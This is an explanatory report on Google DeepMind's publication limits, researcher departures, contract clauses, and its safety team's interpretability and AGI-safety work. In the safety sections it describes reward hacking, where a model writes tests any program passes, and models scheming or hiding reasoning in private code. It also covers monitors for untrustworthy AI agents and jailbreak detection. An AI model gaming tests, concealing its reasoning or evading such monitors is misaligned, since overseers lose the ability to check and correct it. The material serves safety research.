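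Like the blocked comparison of Gemini and GPT-4, a later dispute at OpenAI concerned unwelcome findings. Four people told WIRED that the company had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the scope of its economic research team, and that this research also covered possible disruption, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. The reply described what the team studies and did not address the complaint about what the company lets it publish.

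Meta's Fundamental AI Research group, FAIR, had long released much of its work, including the software library PyTorch. In autumn 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added another review before FAIR could publish. Two people described the new rule, and six said that some FAIR members felt it restricted their freedom. Meta also wanted FAIR to do more for its products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors, which was also Google's reason. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as quoted in heise online's *FAIR*. The complaint could still be justified, because an extra review can delay a paper for months without preventing publication.

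## Staff departures and the clause against criticising the company

When Nicholas Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, he gave the difficulty of publishing as a reason. Few other former staff have said the same in public. They more often mention computing power, the direction of research or Google's military contracts. Colleagues who spoke anonymously mention money and falling behind rivals. But some of DeepMind's British staff signed contracts that forbid them to criticise Google for the rest of their lives, so people who left over its publication rules may have kept quiet.

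### Two hires for every departure

The most detailed figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that sells analyses of where technical specialists work. In August 2026 it compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, including research scientists and research engineers but excluding managers, executives and interns. Nolan, who reported the results, warns that public information may miss some people.

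In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 of these specialists for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring about two. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

The ratio of hires to departures can fall because hiring slows, even if no more people are leaving. A laboratory with 120 hires and 10 departures has a ratio of 12. The ratio drops to 2 if departures rise to 60, or if hires fall to 20 and departures stay at 10. The starting point is also unusual, because Google formed the merged laboratory that quarter. If Zeki counted people who came from Google Brain as hires, the figure of 12 is too high.

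Zeki also reports a "net loss" in language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, but the laboratory may have gained specialists in these areas overall. They made up 19.2 per cent of the past year's leavers and 15.6 per cent of its joiners. At two hires per departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists, and 200 joiners would include about 31.

Two other findings are harder to explain away. Google DeepMind's share of the specialists hired in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, the steepest fall Zeki recorded for a major laboratory in any region. Zeki also found that 13 of the 29 AlphaFold 2 authors it counted have left. In July the Financial Times reported that nearly a quarter had left, but it may have counted a different group of authors or covered a shorter period.

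### The link to publication rules

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the laboratory's stricter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive to people who care about research. The timing alone doesn't show that the rules caused the decline, because much else changed in those three years, including the work itself and what rivals would pay for it. The dates also fit this explanation poorly, since Jeff Dean announced Google Research's first restrictions in February 2023, just before the quarter when the ratio peaked.

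The leavers' destinations are better evidence of whether publication limits drove them away. Over the past year, 25 per cent of them went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. All three also limit what their researchers publish, so someone whose main complaint was a six-month embargo would gain little by moving there. Safety researchers such as Carlini are an exception, because Anthropic does publish safety work. This reasoning does not apply to the other 40 per cent of leavers, some of whom may have gone to universities.

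The rules could still have contributed to departures without anyone naming them. Suppose a rival that keeps its work secret offers a researcher more money. If Google lets her publish freely, she has a reason to stay. If Google restricts her papers too, that reason is much weaker, and if she leaves, she will probably say, truthfully, that she left for the pay.

### Pay, morale and the race

Three current and two former employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the recent departures to large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, sinking morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public. Employees who receive shares before a company goes public can make a fortune if the price then rises, whereas Google's shares have been on the market for years. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google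 the hardest* also lists computing power, a company's chances of leading the field and trust in its leaders as considerations for top researchers, but not freedom to publish.

Axios also spoke to half a dozen current and former employees about morale. Some blamed the Pentagon contract that Google signed in April 2026, while others said people were burning out because they felt one step behind competitors. They said the contract often came up in exit interviews, and asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation.

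Google disputes that large numbers are leaving over the contract. It told Axios that its attrition rate for AI staff (the share who leave in a given period) was lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90 per cent of the people it offers AI jobs accept. Zeki's figures could also be right, because departures may have fallen since 2025 and still be far above their 2023 level, or Google may be hiring less. An attrition rate also gives the departure of a Nobel laureate the same weight as that of a recent graduate, so the losses that worry Google's investors would barely change it.

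Carlini most clearly objected to publication limits among the former staff who have given their reasons by name. Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou and Andrew Dai left over research priorities and computing power, and Alex Turner and Sofia Liguori left over military work. The reasons for some of the most prominent departures are less clear. Noam Shazeer went to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic in June 2026, but neither Axios nor Nolan quotes a reason from either man. David Silver, the first author of the AlphaGo papers, left after nearly 13 years to found Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5.1 billion, so the money may have attracted him whatever he thought of the publication rules.

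### The Pentagon contract

Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Google's contract allows the US military to use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose", including planning missions and choosing targets. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the contract. Members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind also voted 98 per cent in favour of a bid to unionise, but only union members voted, so the result doesn't measure opinion across the whole laboratory.

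Turner, a research scientist, had tried to change the terms before Google signed. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says they never replied. He learned of the signing late one night from a group chat, and left on 9 June without another job.

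His longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, explains why he had focused on Jeff Dean. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might listen if a few people who were very hard to replace were ready to leave. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon similar terms, but Turner does not think Dean threatened to resign. Dean did leave in August, on the day Google announced its change of leadership. Turner approves of the departure, but acknowledges that no public information connects it with the contract.

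Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked on moving electricity through the grid more efficiently. She told Breese that after returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she urged her team to discuss Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. A senior manager refused to put it on a meeting agenda. She posted news articles in internal channels, and those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". Google has said that its work for Israel is not aimed at sensitive military uses. After the Pentagon contract, Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop working, and she resigned on 20 October 2026.

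*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she no longer believed the laboratory's technology would benefit society. Neither she nor Turner blamed the embargo. Both wanted to influence how Google used its AI, and greater freedom to publish papers would not have given them that influence.

### Paid to wait

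In April 2025 Business Insider reported that some of Google DeepMind's UK staff had non-compete agreements, which stop departing staff from joining a competitor for a set period. Slashdot's *Google DeepMind Has a Weapon in the AI Talent Wars* (2025) reproduces the main findings, which came from four former employees. The period could last up to 12 months, depending on a person's seniority and the importance of their work. Two of the four said that six months was common, even for staff on Gemini who didn't manage anyone. Some people spent the time on "garden leave", when the company keeps paying them but gives them no work.

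Google DeepMind's noncompete terms can leave departing researchers with a year of pay and no work. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) quotes a former employee who asked who would want to hire a researcher who could not start for a year, and called that "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, who had moved from DeepMind to Microsoft, wrote that someone contacted him "in despair" every week to ask how to escape these terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*. Microsoft recruits from DeepMind, so de Freitas has an interest in discrediting the terms.

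Non-competes protect much the same knowledge as the embargo on strategic papers. Holding back a paper for six months achieves little if one of its authors can join OpenAI next week and explain the method. If that author has a six-month non-compete and resigns on the day the embargo begins, the paper may be public before they start their new job. However, many of Google's AI researchers work in California, which does not enforce non-competes.

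The waiting period also makes departures harder to date. A researcher who resigned in April 2025, when the embargo became public, might not have appeared at a competitor until a year later. Zeki uses public information, so it could have recorded the move long after the researcher decided to leave. This is another reason not to read much into how closely its figures follow the publication rules.

### A ban on criticism for life

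In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter about their right to warn the public of AI's risks. Seven gave their names. As the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported, the signatories wanted protection from retaliation and said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account.

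The letter followed a dispute over the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. The journalist Kelsey Piper had seen it, and Willison quotes her description on his blog. The agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke its terms could lose all the shares they had earned.

Google DeepMind's own lifetime clause against criticism attracted attention in October 2026, when Liguori told the BBC she had decided to ignore it. Colleagues in Britain then checked their contracts and found similar wording. The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November after examining one contract and interviewing two employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind faces protest over contracts that ban criticism for life* (2026). The number of employees with the clause is not public.

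This contract term, called a non-disparagement clause, forbids employees to criticise their employer. Some articles call it an NDA, but an NDA, or non-disclosure agreement, forbids employees to reveal confidential information, such as a secret training method, even if they praise it. An engineer who says that Gemini did badly on a public test reveals nothing confidential but may still break a non-disparagement clause.

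Wilkins (2026) notes in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that many DeepMind employees agreed to the clause as a condition of employment, whereas OpenAI's staff received theirs when they left. The reports mention no loss of shares at DeepMind, so Google would presumably have to sue a former employee to enforce the clause. That possibility frightened Liguori, who told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but that a lawsuit from one of the world's most valuable companies was different.

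Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, which some compared to George Orwell's *1984*. One said, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*).

### What Google conceded

A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had always encouraged open dialogue about safety, and that employees could raise concerns through internal channels. Google had also changed its contracts for new staff. The A.V. Club says it removed the agreement, but Radar Digital specifies that it removed the part that applied after employment ended, so new employees may still face the ban while they work there. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest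 Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) confirms that existing contracts remain unchanged.

Breese credits Liguori with helping to force the concession. The executive's assurance did come within about two weeks of her resignation, but Google said only that it had updated the contracts "recently", which could mean before she spoke.

Google's public promise not to sue helps people who have already left, because the company would look bad if it broke the promise. It is less useful to someone who might speak out in five years, who would have to trust future managers to keep it. Staff therefore want Google to delete the clause from old contracts too. If Google does not intend to enforce the clause, it would lose almost nothing by deleting it, and a single letter releasing everyone would be enough. Google has not sent one, which makes the employees' suspicion of intimidation more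 plausible, although lawyers often move slowly and only a month has passed since the Post's report.

Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the public interest, even after they leave, and a contract cannot prevent such a disclosure. But the disclosure has to meet specific conditions, and Radar Digital points out that these do not cover all public criticism. An employee who revealed that Google had hidden evidence of a serious danger to users would have a much better case than one who said its military contracts were immoral or its publication rules too strict.

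Another DeepMind engineer is already testing the law's reach with a claim for unlawful dismissal, which the campaign group Foxglove announced in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). He had handed out flyers in the London offices about Google's work for Israel's military and emailed colleagues about its 2025 decision to drop its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. He argues that he was acting as a whistleblower, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. Like Timnit Gebru in 2020, he disagrees with Google about whether he resigned. Google DeepMind disputes his account.

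### Papers and speech

The publication review covers research that employees do for Google, and the company can reasonably claim some control over results it paid for. The clause covers opinions, including those unrelated to the employee's research. Liguori's work on electricity grids was an unlikely target for an embargo on generative AI, but her contract still forbade her to criticise Google's dealings with the Pentagon. Carlini, by contrast, could explain publicly why he was leaving, but he had struggled for years to get his papers approved.

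If Google deleted the clause against criticising the company from every contract, a former employee could say that the company had blocked a paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities and that this was wrong. She still could not post the paper, because the unpublished results would remain confidential. But she and others could say whether such decisions had made them leave, which would be much better evidence of why staff left than the timing of Zeki's figures.

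## Publishing safety and interpretability research

Carlini struggled to get papers on security flaws approved, but other safety researchers at Google DeepMind have published regularly since the laboratory tightened its rules. They have released free tools for looking inside language models, a report that those tools failed an important test, and a plan for making very capable AI safe. These releases concern Google's open models or systems that nobody has built yet. Papers like Carlini's are riskier for a company because they describe flaws in models that people already use.

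### The safety team

Since 2016, DeepMind has had a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Rohin Shah now leads the team. Neel Nanda leads a group working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained model reaches its answers.

In a February 2025 recruitment post for Google DeepMind, Shah wrote that most members of his team chose their own projects, provided they could convince him that the work might help and find enough colleagues to join them. Researchers elsewhere in the company had complained of losing chips to Gemini, but he said none of the team's projects was short of computing power. About ten members also supervised outside researchers, around 50 of them in a year, who produced about 25 papers. Shah recommended this kind of outside supervision for work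 that did not need Google's models or chips.

Shah's page on the forum LessWrong lists some of the team's 2025 publications, including work on detecting AI systems that scheme against people (July) and on making Gemini 2.5 Flash less prone to flattery and jailbreaks (November). A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) also mentions tests for dangerous capabilities, a method for measuring AI progress over several years, and a plan for controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy.

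### How a sparse autoencoder works

The interpretability group's largest releases are collections of sparse autoencoders, which help researchers interpret a model's internal numbers. At each layer, a language model represents a word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated subjects. One common explanation, given in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), is that the model has more concepts to store than numbers to store them in, so it uses a different combination of numbers for each concept.

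Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the model uses them for three concepts. Text about France produces (4, 0), text about cooking (0, 4), and text about law (−4, −4). The first number changes for both France and law, so it has no single meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that converts the two numbers into three "features", ideally one per concept. It calculates

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

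where x is the layer's list of numbers, c is the list of features, and M and b contain numbers that the autoencoder learns in training. ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. In this example b can be zero, and M can produce the features x₁, x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂)/2. For text about law these come to −4, −4 and 4. ReLU turns them into 0, 0 and 4, so only the law feature is active.

The autoencoder then uses the features to approximate the original numbers. Each feature has its own direction, here (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The autoencoder multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds the results. For law, 4 × (−1, −1) gives back (−4, −4). During training, the autoencoder adjusts its own numbers to make the rebuilt list as accurate as possible while keeping few features active, which is why it is called sparse.

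The method works less well when concepts interfere with each other. French cooking produces (4, 4), and the autoencoder finds both concepts, but French law produces (4, 0) + (−4, −4) = (0, −4). The features are then 0, −4 and 2, so after ReLU the autoencoder misses France and finds only law, at half its proper strength.

A real autoencoder may have hundreds of thousands of unlabeled features. Researchers look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those passages have in common. They can also have another language model describe the feature, then check the description by having the model use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new passages.

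### Gemma Scope

In August 2024, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released autoencoders for Gemma 2, a generation of Google's downloadable models. The autoencoders cover every layer of the versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and some layers of the 27-billion version. The researchers said that few groups outside industry could use the method because a full set cost so much to train. They published the autoencoders' weights, quality scores for each one, a tutorial and an interactive demonstration.

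With these, a university researcher who wants to know why a chatbot flatters its users can run Gemma on her own computer and list the features that are active when it gives flattering answers. If weakening one of them stops the flattery, she has evidence that the feature contributes to it, which she could not have got by reading the chatbot's answers. Others can check her result by downloading the same files and repeating the experiment.

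The second collection, *Gemma Scope 2*, is much larger and covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it includes autoencoders for every layer of both the basic models and the versions trained to chat. Most have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, though some have a million. In a medium setting, between 30 and 60 features are active at once. The release also contains transcoders, which imitate the calculation inside a layer and so help researchers trace how some features lead to others.

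Google DeepMind (2025) compared the collection to a microscope and hoped researchers would use it to investigate jailbreaks, false statements and flattery. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) lets people explore safety-related features of the largest Gemma 3 model in a web browser. In one example of outside research, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses the tools to study what further training does to a model.

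McDougall's paper is dated 16 September 2025, but Google DeepMind did not announce the release until 19 December. Slow internal approval could explain the three-month gap. The team could also have still been preparing hundreds of files and a demonstration, or the date could just be when somebody started the document.

### Why Gemma and not Gemini

An autoencoder for Gemini would be of little use to outsiders, because it takes the model's activations as input and only someone with Gemini's weights can obtain them. To make it useful, Google would also have to release the weights, and would then lose control of its main AI product.

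Publishing the autoencoders alone would still give competitors information about Gemini. The matrix M has one column for each number in the layer's list, so counting the columns would reveal the layer's width. A set covering every layer would also reveal the number of layers, and competitors could then roughly estimate Gemini's size. Google keeps that size secret, whereas Gemma's structure is already public.

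Using Gemma makes the research reproducible, but the findings may not apply to Google's best systems. For example, a feature that causes flattery in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model may have no equivalent in Gemini. Only Google's staff can check this, so outsiders have to wait for them to publish the results.

### The negative results

In March 2025, seven months after the first Gemma Scope was released, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders had done badly on a practical task. They published the findings as an informal post because they did not think the material suited a paper. Seven of the eight authors had also worked on Gemma Scope.

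The researchers wanted to know whether autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including those disguised with a kind of jailbreak the detector had not seen. They expected autoencoders to do well because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features, such as danger or violence, should be less easily misled by accidental patterns in its training examples.

The alternative was a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in machine learning. It multiplies each number in a layer by a weight, adds up the results, and treats a high total as a sign of harm. The researchers trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They used the numbers from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as one asking how many words a dangerous request contains, which the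 model can answer without helping anyone do anything dangerous.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A detector using a single autoencoder feature could not learn the training examples properly. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

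To test whether the autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, the researchers trained them further on chats, but this closed only about half the gap. They also gave a linear probe an autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals. The probe's performance barely changed on the training prompts but fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or by 0.039 when the autoencoder had been further trained on chats. The autoencoder was evidently discarding information that the probe needed.

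The autoencoders helped the team find a fault in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by using punctuation. They corrected this and similar problems before the main test. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is a little unfair to autoencoders, although *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study, found that simple methods could reveal such patterns too. It also found no consistent improvement from adding autoencoders to other detectors.

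Smith and colleagues temporarily set aside basic research on autoencoders and suggested that their field had invested too much in it, though they did not call the tools useless. They acknowledged that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could fail this test. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later for outsiders who wanted to continue the research.

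In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a broader change of direction, in which Nanda's group would stop trying to understand models completely and choose problems where it could measure progress on today's systems. Nanda drew partly on Anthropic's research into whether a Claude model could detect that it was being tested, in which a simple method had worked better than complicated ones. Google's researchers thus benefited from a competitor's openness, and other laboratories could save money by reading about Google's failed experiment.

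The post by Smith and colleagues shows that Google DeepMind lets researchers publish negative results about their own methods. Google's managers were less tolerant in 2022, when they refused to clear "Stronger Baselines", which criticised the company's AI for chip design, but that paper challenged colleagues' work in *Nature*. The post is weak evidence of what would happen to a paper reporting a serious fault in Gemini, because its findings did no harm to a product. If anything, the success of the linear probe, which takes little compute, was good news for a company that has to check enormous numbers of prompts.

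### A plan for AGI

The safety team's most ambitious publication of 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, came out in April, a day after the press reported the embargo on strategic papers. It has about 30 authors and treats AGI by 2030 as plausible. Shah discussed it in an interview that Wiblin recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 4 December 2025.

The plan assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, the team can study each generation of models to anticipate problems in the next few, and does not need a complete solution for machines far more intelligent than people. Shah said the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. If the team foresaw a problem it was unprepared for, the laboratory might slow or pause development. People who expect a sudden leap in ability would find the plan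 inadequate, because the warning might come too late.

The team also proposes treating AI systems inside the company like employees who might be untrustworthy. An AI agent would have its own identity and would have to request each permission it needed and give a reason. Another program would monitor its work and report anything suspicious to a person. Shah regretted that the paper said little about this and said the team's thinking had developed since. Google later published a separate plan for such controls.

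A plan like this is easy to share because it doesn't reveal how to build a better chatbot, and the company gains if regulators and competitors adopt its approach. But outsiders can learn from it only what the team intends, not whether Google will do it. In the interview, Shah was careful to say "planning" and not "committing".

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model is planning to deceive its users, a person or another program may be able to find signs of this in the chain of thought. Shah and Anca Dragan argued for protecting this opportunity in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute. The institute, a platform for ideas about AGI, states that its essays do not represent Google's official view. The essay still has some influence inside the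 company because Dragan helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that he thinks models will keep revealing their reasoning because a transformer passes information through its layers in only one direction. It can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing a word and reading it again. Suppose a model has 50 layers, each able to do one step, and a problem takes 200 steps in sequence. One pass covers 50 steps, so the model needs four passes and must write something down at least three times.

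A model could in theory write its reasoning in a private code. Shah thought this unlikely in the near future, because models learn to reason mainly from human writing and later training is too inefficient to teach them an entirely new language. He expected readable reasoning to last about another four or five years. Some months earlier, he had asked a conference audience whether it would last even one or two years, and their opinions were divided.

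Researchers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning sooner if developers adopt designs that don't put it into words. Some researchers have experimented with feeding a model's internal numbers back into it without turning them into words, and Google DeepMind published a paper on deliberation in a model's internal numbers in December 2024. Shah's team has developed a way to calculate how many steps a given design can perform without putting them into words. Other developers can apply the measure to their own models, and a regulator or an industry agreement could use it to set a limit.

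Such a limit would only work if competitors accepted it too, since a company that kept its models readable might lose customers to one that did not. This gives Google a reason to publish. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute, among others. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed that all three companies had begun to discuss the subject in the documents they release with new models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended that developers publish tests of how readable their models' reasoning is.

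### Where safety and secrecy conflict

Some safety research also makes models more capable. MONA, a training method from Shah's team, is meant to stop models from cheating to earn a reward. For example, a model may have to write tests for a program and then write the program. In ordinary reinforcement learning, success at the end rewards both steps, so the model may learn to write tests that any program would pass. With MONA, an overseer grades the tests on how useful they expect them to be, and grades the program separately. Easy tests no longer earn a share of the later reward, even if the overseer would never have noticed that they were too easy.

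The drawback is that a brilliant step may also get a low grade if the overseer does not understand it. AlphaGo might never have surpassed human players if people had graded each move. Still, Shah guesses that MONA would improve today's models overall because they would get feedback on each step, though it would need much more human effort. The paper did not test this. Google DeepMind published the paper even though, if he is right, a competitor could use MONA to build a better product and a strict reviewer could call the paper strategic.

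Shah also said that companies might want to protect some information for safety reasons. Dangerous details appear in tests of whether a model can help make biological or nuclear weapons, and outside evaluators may not guard them as well as Google does. Publishing a safeguard in full can also help an AI system evade it, if the description ends up in the system's training data. Shah proposed filtering such papers out of the data, but this works only for developers who do it.

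The November 2025 study of Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that the laboratory does publish on Gemini's faults, at least when it can also report an improvement. A study that found a serious fault and no remedy would be harder to defend to the managers who sell the product, although outsiders might need it more urgently. Responsible disclosure would justify a delay while Google repaired a fault that criminals could exploit, but it would not justify withholding a finding that Gemini flatters people, since users could protect themselves if they knew.

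Outsiders also cannot fully check research on the strongest models. They can send Gemini 2.5 Flash the same jailbreaks and count how many succeed, but they cannot examine its weights before and after Google's additional training. In the February 2025 post, Shah listed access to the best models' weights and to confidential knowledge as reasons to do safety research inside a company. That access also makes the results hard for others to reproduce. He would like independent auditors to examine companies in detail and publish reports, redacted if necessary.

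The team's papers give more detail than Google's safety documents for products, which Shah regards mainly as records of a formal decision. He said that policy specialists sometimes tell him they value the technical details in those documents, but when he asks, they usually have not heard of the papers that explain the tests more fully.

### No public exemption from review

Google has not announced an exemption for safety papers from its publication review or six-month embargo, and neither Shah nor Nanda has publicly described one. Many safety papers may avoid the embargo because they would not help a competitor. That would follow from Google's definition of a strategic paper, which managers could change or apply more strictly.

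Shah came closest to the subject in the February 2025 post, where he wrote that the laboratory had some bureaucracy and that "sometimes it tries to block things for silly reasons". He said the team took important matters to more senior people to get the right decision, and that this caused delays but did not happen often to any one researcher. He was trying to recruit people, and he was describing bureaucracy in general, not the review of papers. In the interview he said he wanted to keep publishing papers on the team's tests "where we can", which implies some limit but does not explain it.

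Carlini's account, published less than two weeks after that post's deadline for applications, is much less favourable. He had spent seven years at Google and had fought for most of the last few to change its approach to security research. Before he resigned, he had suggested to colleagues ways to improve the approval process. He thought no single organisation could solve the security problems of language models, so researchers needed to share their findings.

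He considered starting a non-profit, which had attracted interest from potential funders, or becoming an academic. He chose Anthropic because he wanted to influence the design of leading models before their release, and because he could easily leave if it went badly. He planned to stay for a year but seems to have stayed longer, since Willison (2026) later named him alongside two Anthropic team leaders who were due to meet US officials. One of them, Dave Orr, had been among the leaders of Google DeepMind's safety team in February 2025. Orr's reasons for moving are not public.

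Shah and Carlini may both be right. Shah's team concentrates on future systems, so most of its papers don't embarrass anyone. Carlini attacked existing models, and a successful attack can embarrass the company that sells the model, which may be Google or a rival, as with the reportedly blocked paper on ChatGPT. Shah's team also had Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as its executive sponsor, which must have helped when it disputed a decision. Shah and Carlini both had some interest in how they described the laboratory, since Shah was hiring and Carlini was explaining his departure. But Carlini gained little by complaining about a process he was leaving, and he could have made a stronger case if he had not kept the details private.

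In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah wrote that the safety team had significant support from the laboratory's leaders. The following month, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Google was moving its separate 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which raised fears about the team's access, independence and ability to detect threats.

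### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has the clearest public position of the three companies. Its stated policy is to publish safety research, so a researcher there can appeal to that policy when a manager objects to a safety paper. At Google DeepMind, the researcher has to persuade the manager or find a more senior one who agrees.

The only count Shah has offered does not show this difference. He estimated that Google DeepMind and Anthropic produced similar numbers of papers on AGI safety in 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI produced fewer. He thought Anthropic's safety team was probably much larger than his own. He called the comparison very crude. It covers the period before the reported embargo and leaves out papers that the companies refused to publish.

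By 2026 the Google team thought it differed from both rivals mainly in what it chose to study. In another recruitment post, Farquhar and Shah wrote that it preferred settling factual disagreements to campaigning. For example, some researchers had demonstrated how training a model on its chain of thought can go wrong, whereas their team had studied when such training is risky and when it is not. They also admitted that their interest in future systems had probably made them late to useful work on present ones. This is their own view of how they compare with their competitors. If it is accurate, the team's own preferences have kept many of its papers from addressing Gemini's current faults, without any intervention by reviewers.

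The team is also spending less time on research for publication. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that it now concentrates more on putting safety measures into use. Shah had already told 80,000 Hours that he needed engineers who would carry out an obvious idea more than researchers who wanted to write a clever paper about the best one. The change may well make Gemini safer, but if the team publishes less as a result, outsiders will not be able to tell whether its researchers have been busy with Gemini or held up by reviewers.

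## The late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The safety team's papers mostly concern open models and future systems, but Google also publishes safety results for its products, and in 2025 some of these were late. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, available to the public on 25 March. It published its first safety results for the model on 16 April, and its first results on dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, on 28 April. Sixty British lawmakers later accused the company of breaking an international pledge. Google had signed such pledges in 2023 and 2024, but neither set a deadline for publishing results.

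### What Google published, and when

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days after the model's release and is seven pages long. It compares the model with five rival models on a dozen tests of ability. The safety results are five automated scores, each given only as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the rate of violations of Google's rules for text fell by 3.6 percentage points. The card doesn't give the starting rate, so a reader can't tell whether it fell from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent or from 40 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

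Google tests for dangerous capabilities under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy for models that might cause severe harm. In the April card, it listed these tests without results, mentioned no outside testers, and said a separate report was "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests before the release.

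On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages, according to TIME. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a further revision dated 9 May, covers the March version of the model and a newer one from 6 May. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds to give Google time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level, but it passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google thought a version released in the next few months might reach the critical level, and said it was speeding up its safeguards.

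Fortune (2025) dates the fuller technical report to late June, about three months after the public got access to the model. The table uses the May model card and Google's June report to show how many hacking challenges each successive version solved. The easy challenges are at the level of a college student, and the hard ones are at the level of an experienced professional.

| Difficulty | 25 March version | 6 May version | June report |
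|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Medium | 11 of 28 | 13 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Hard | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

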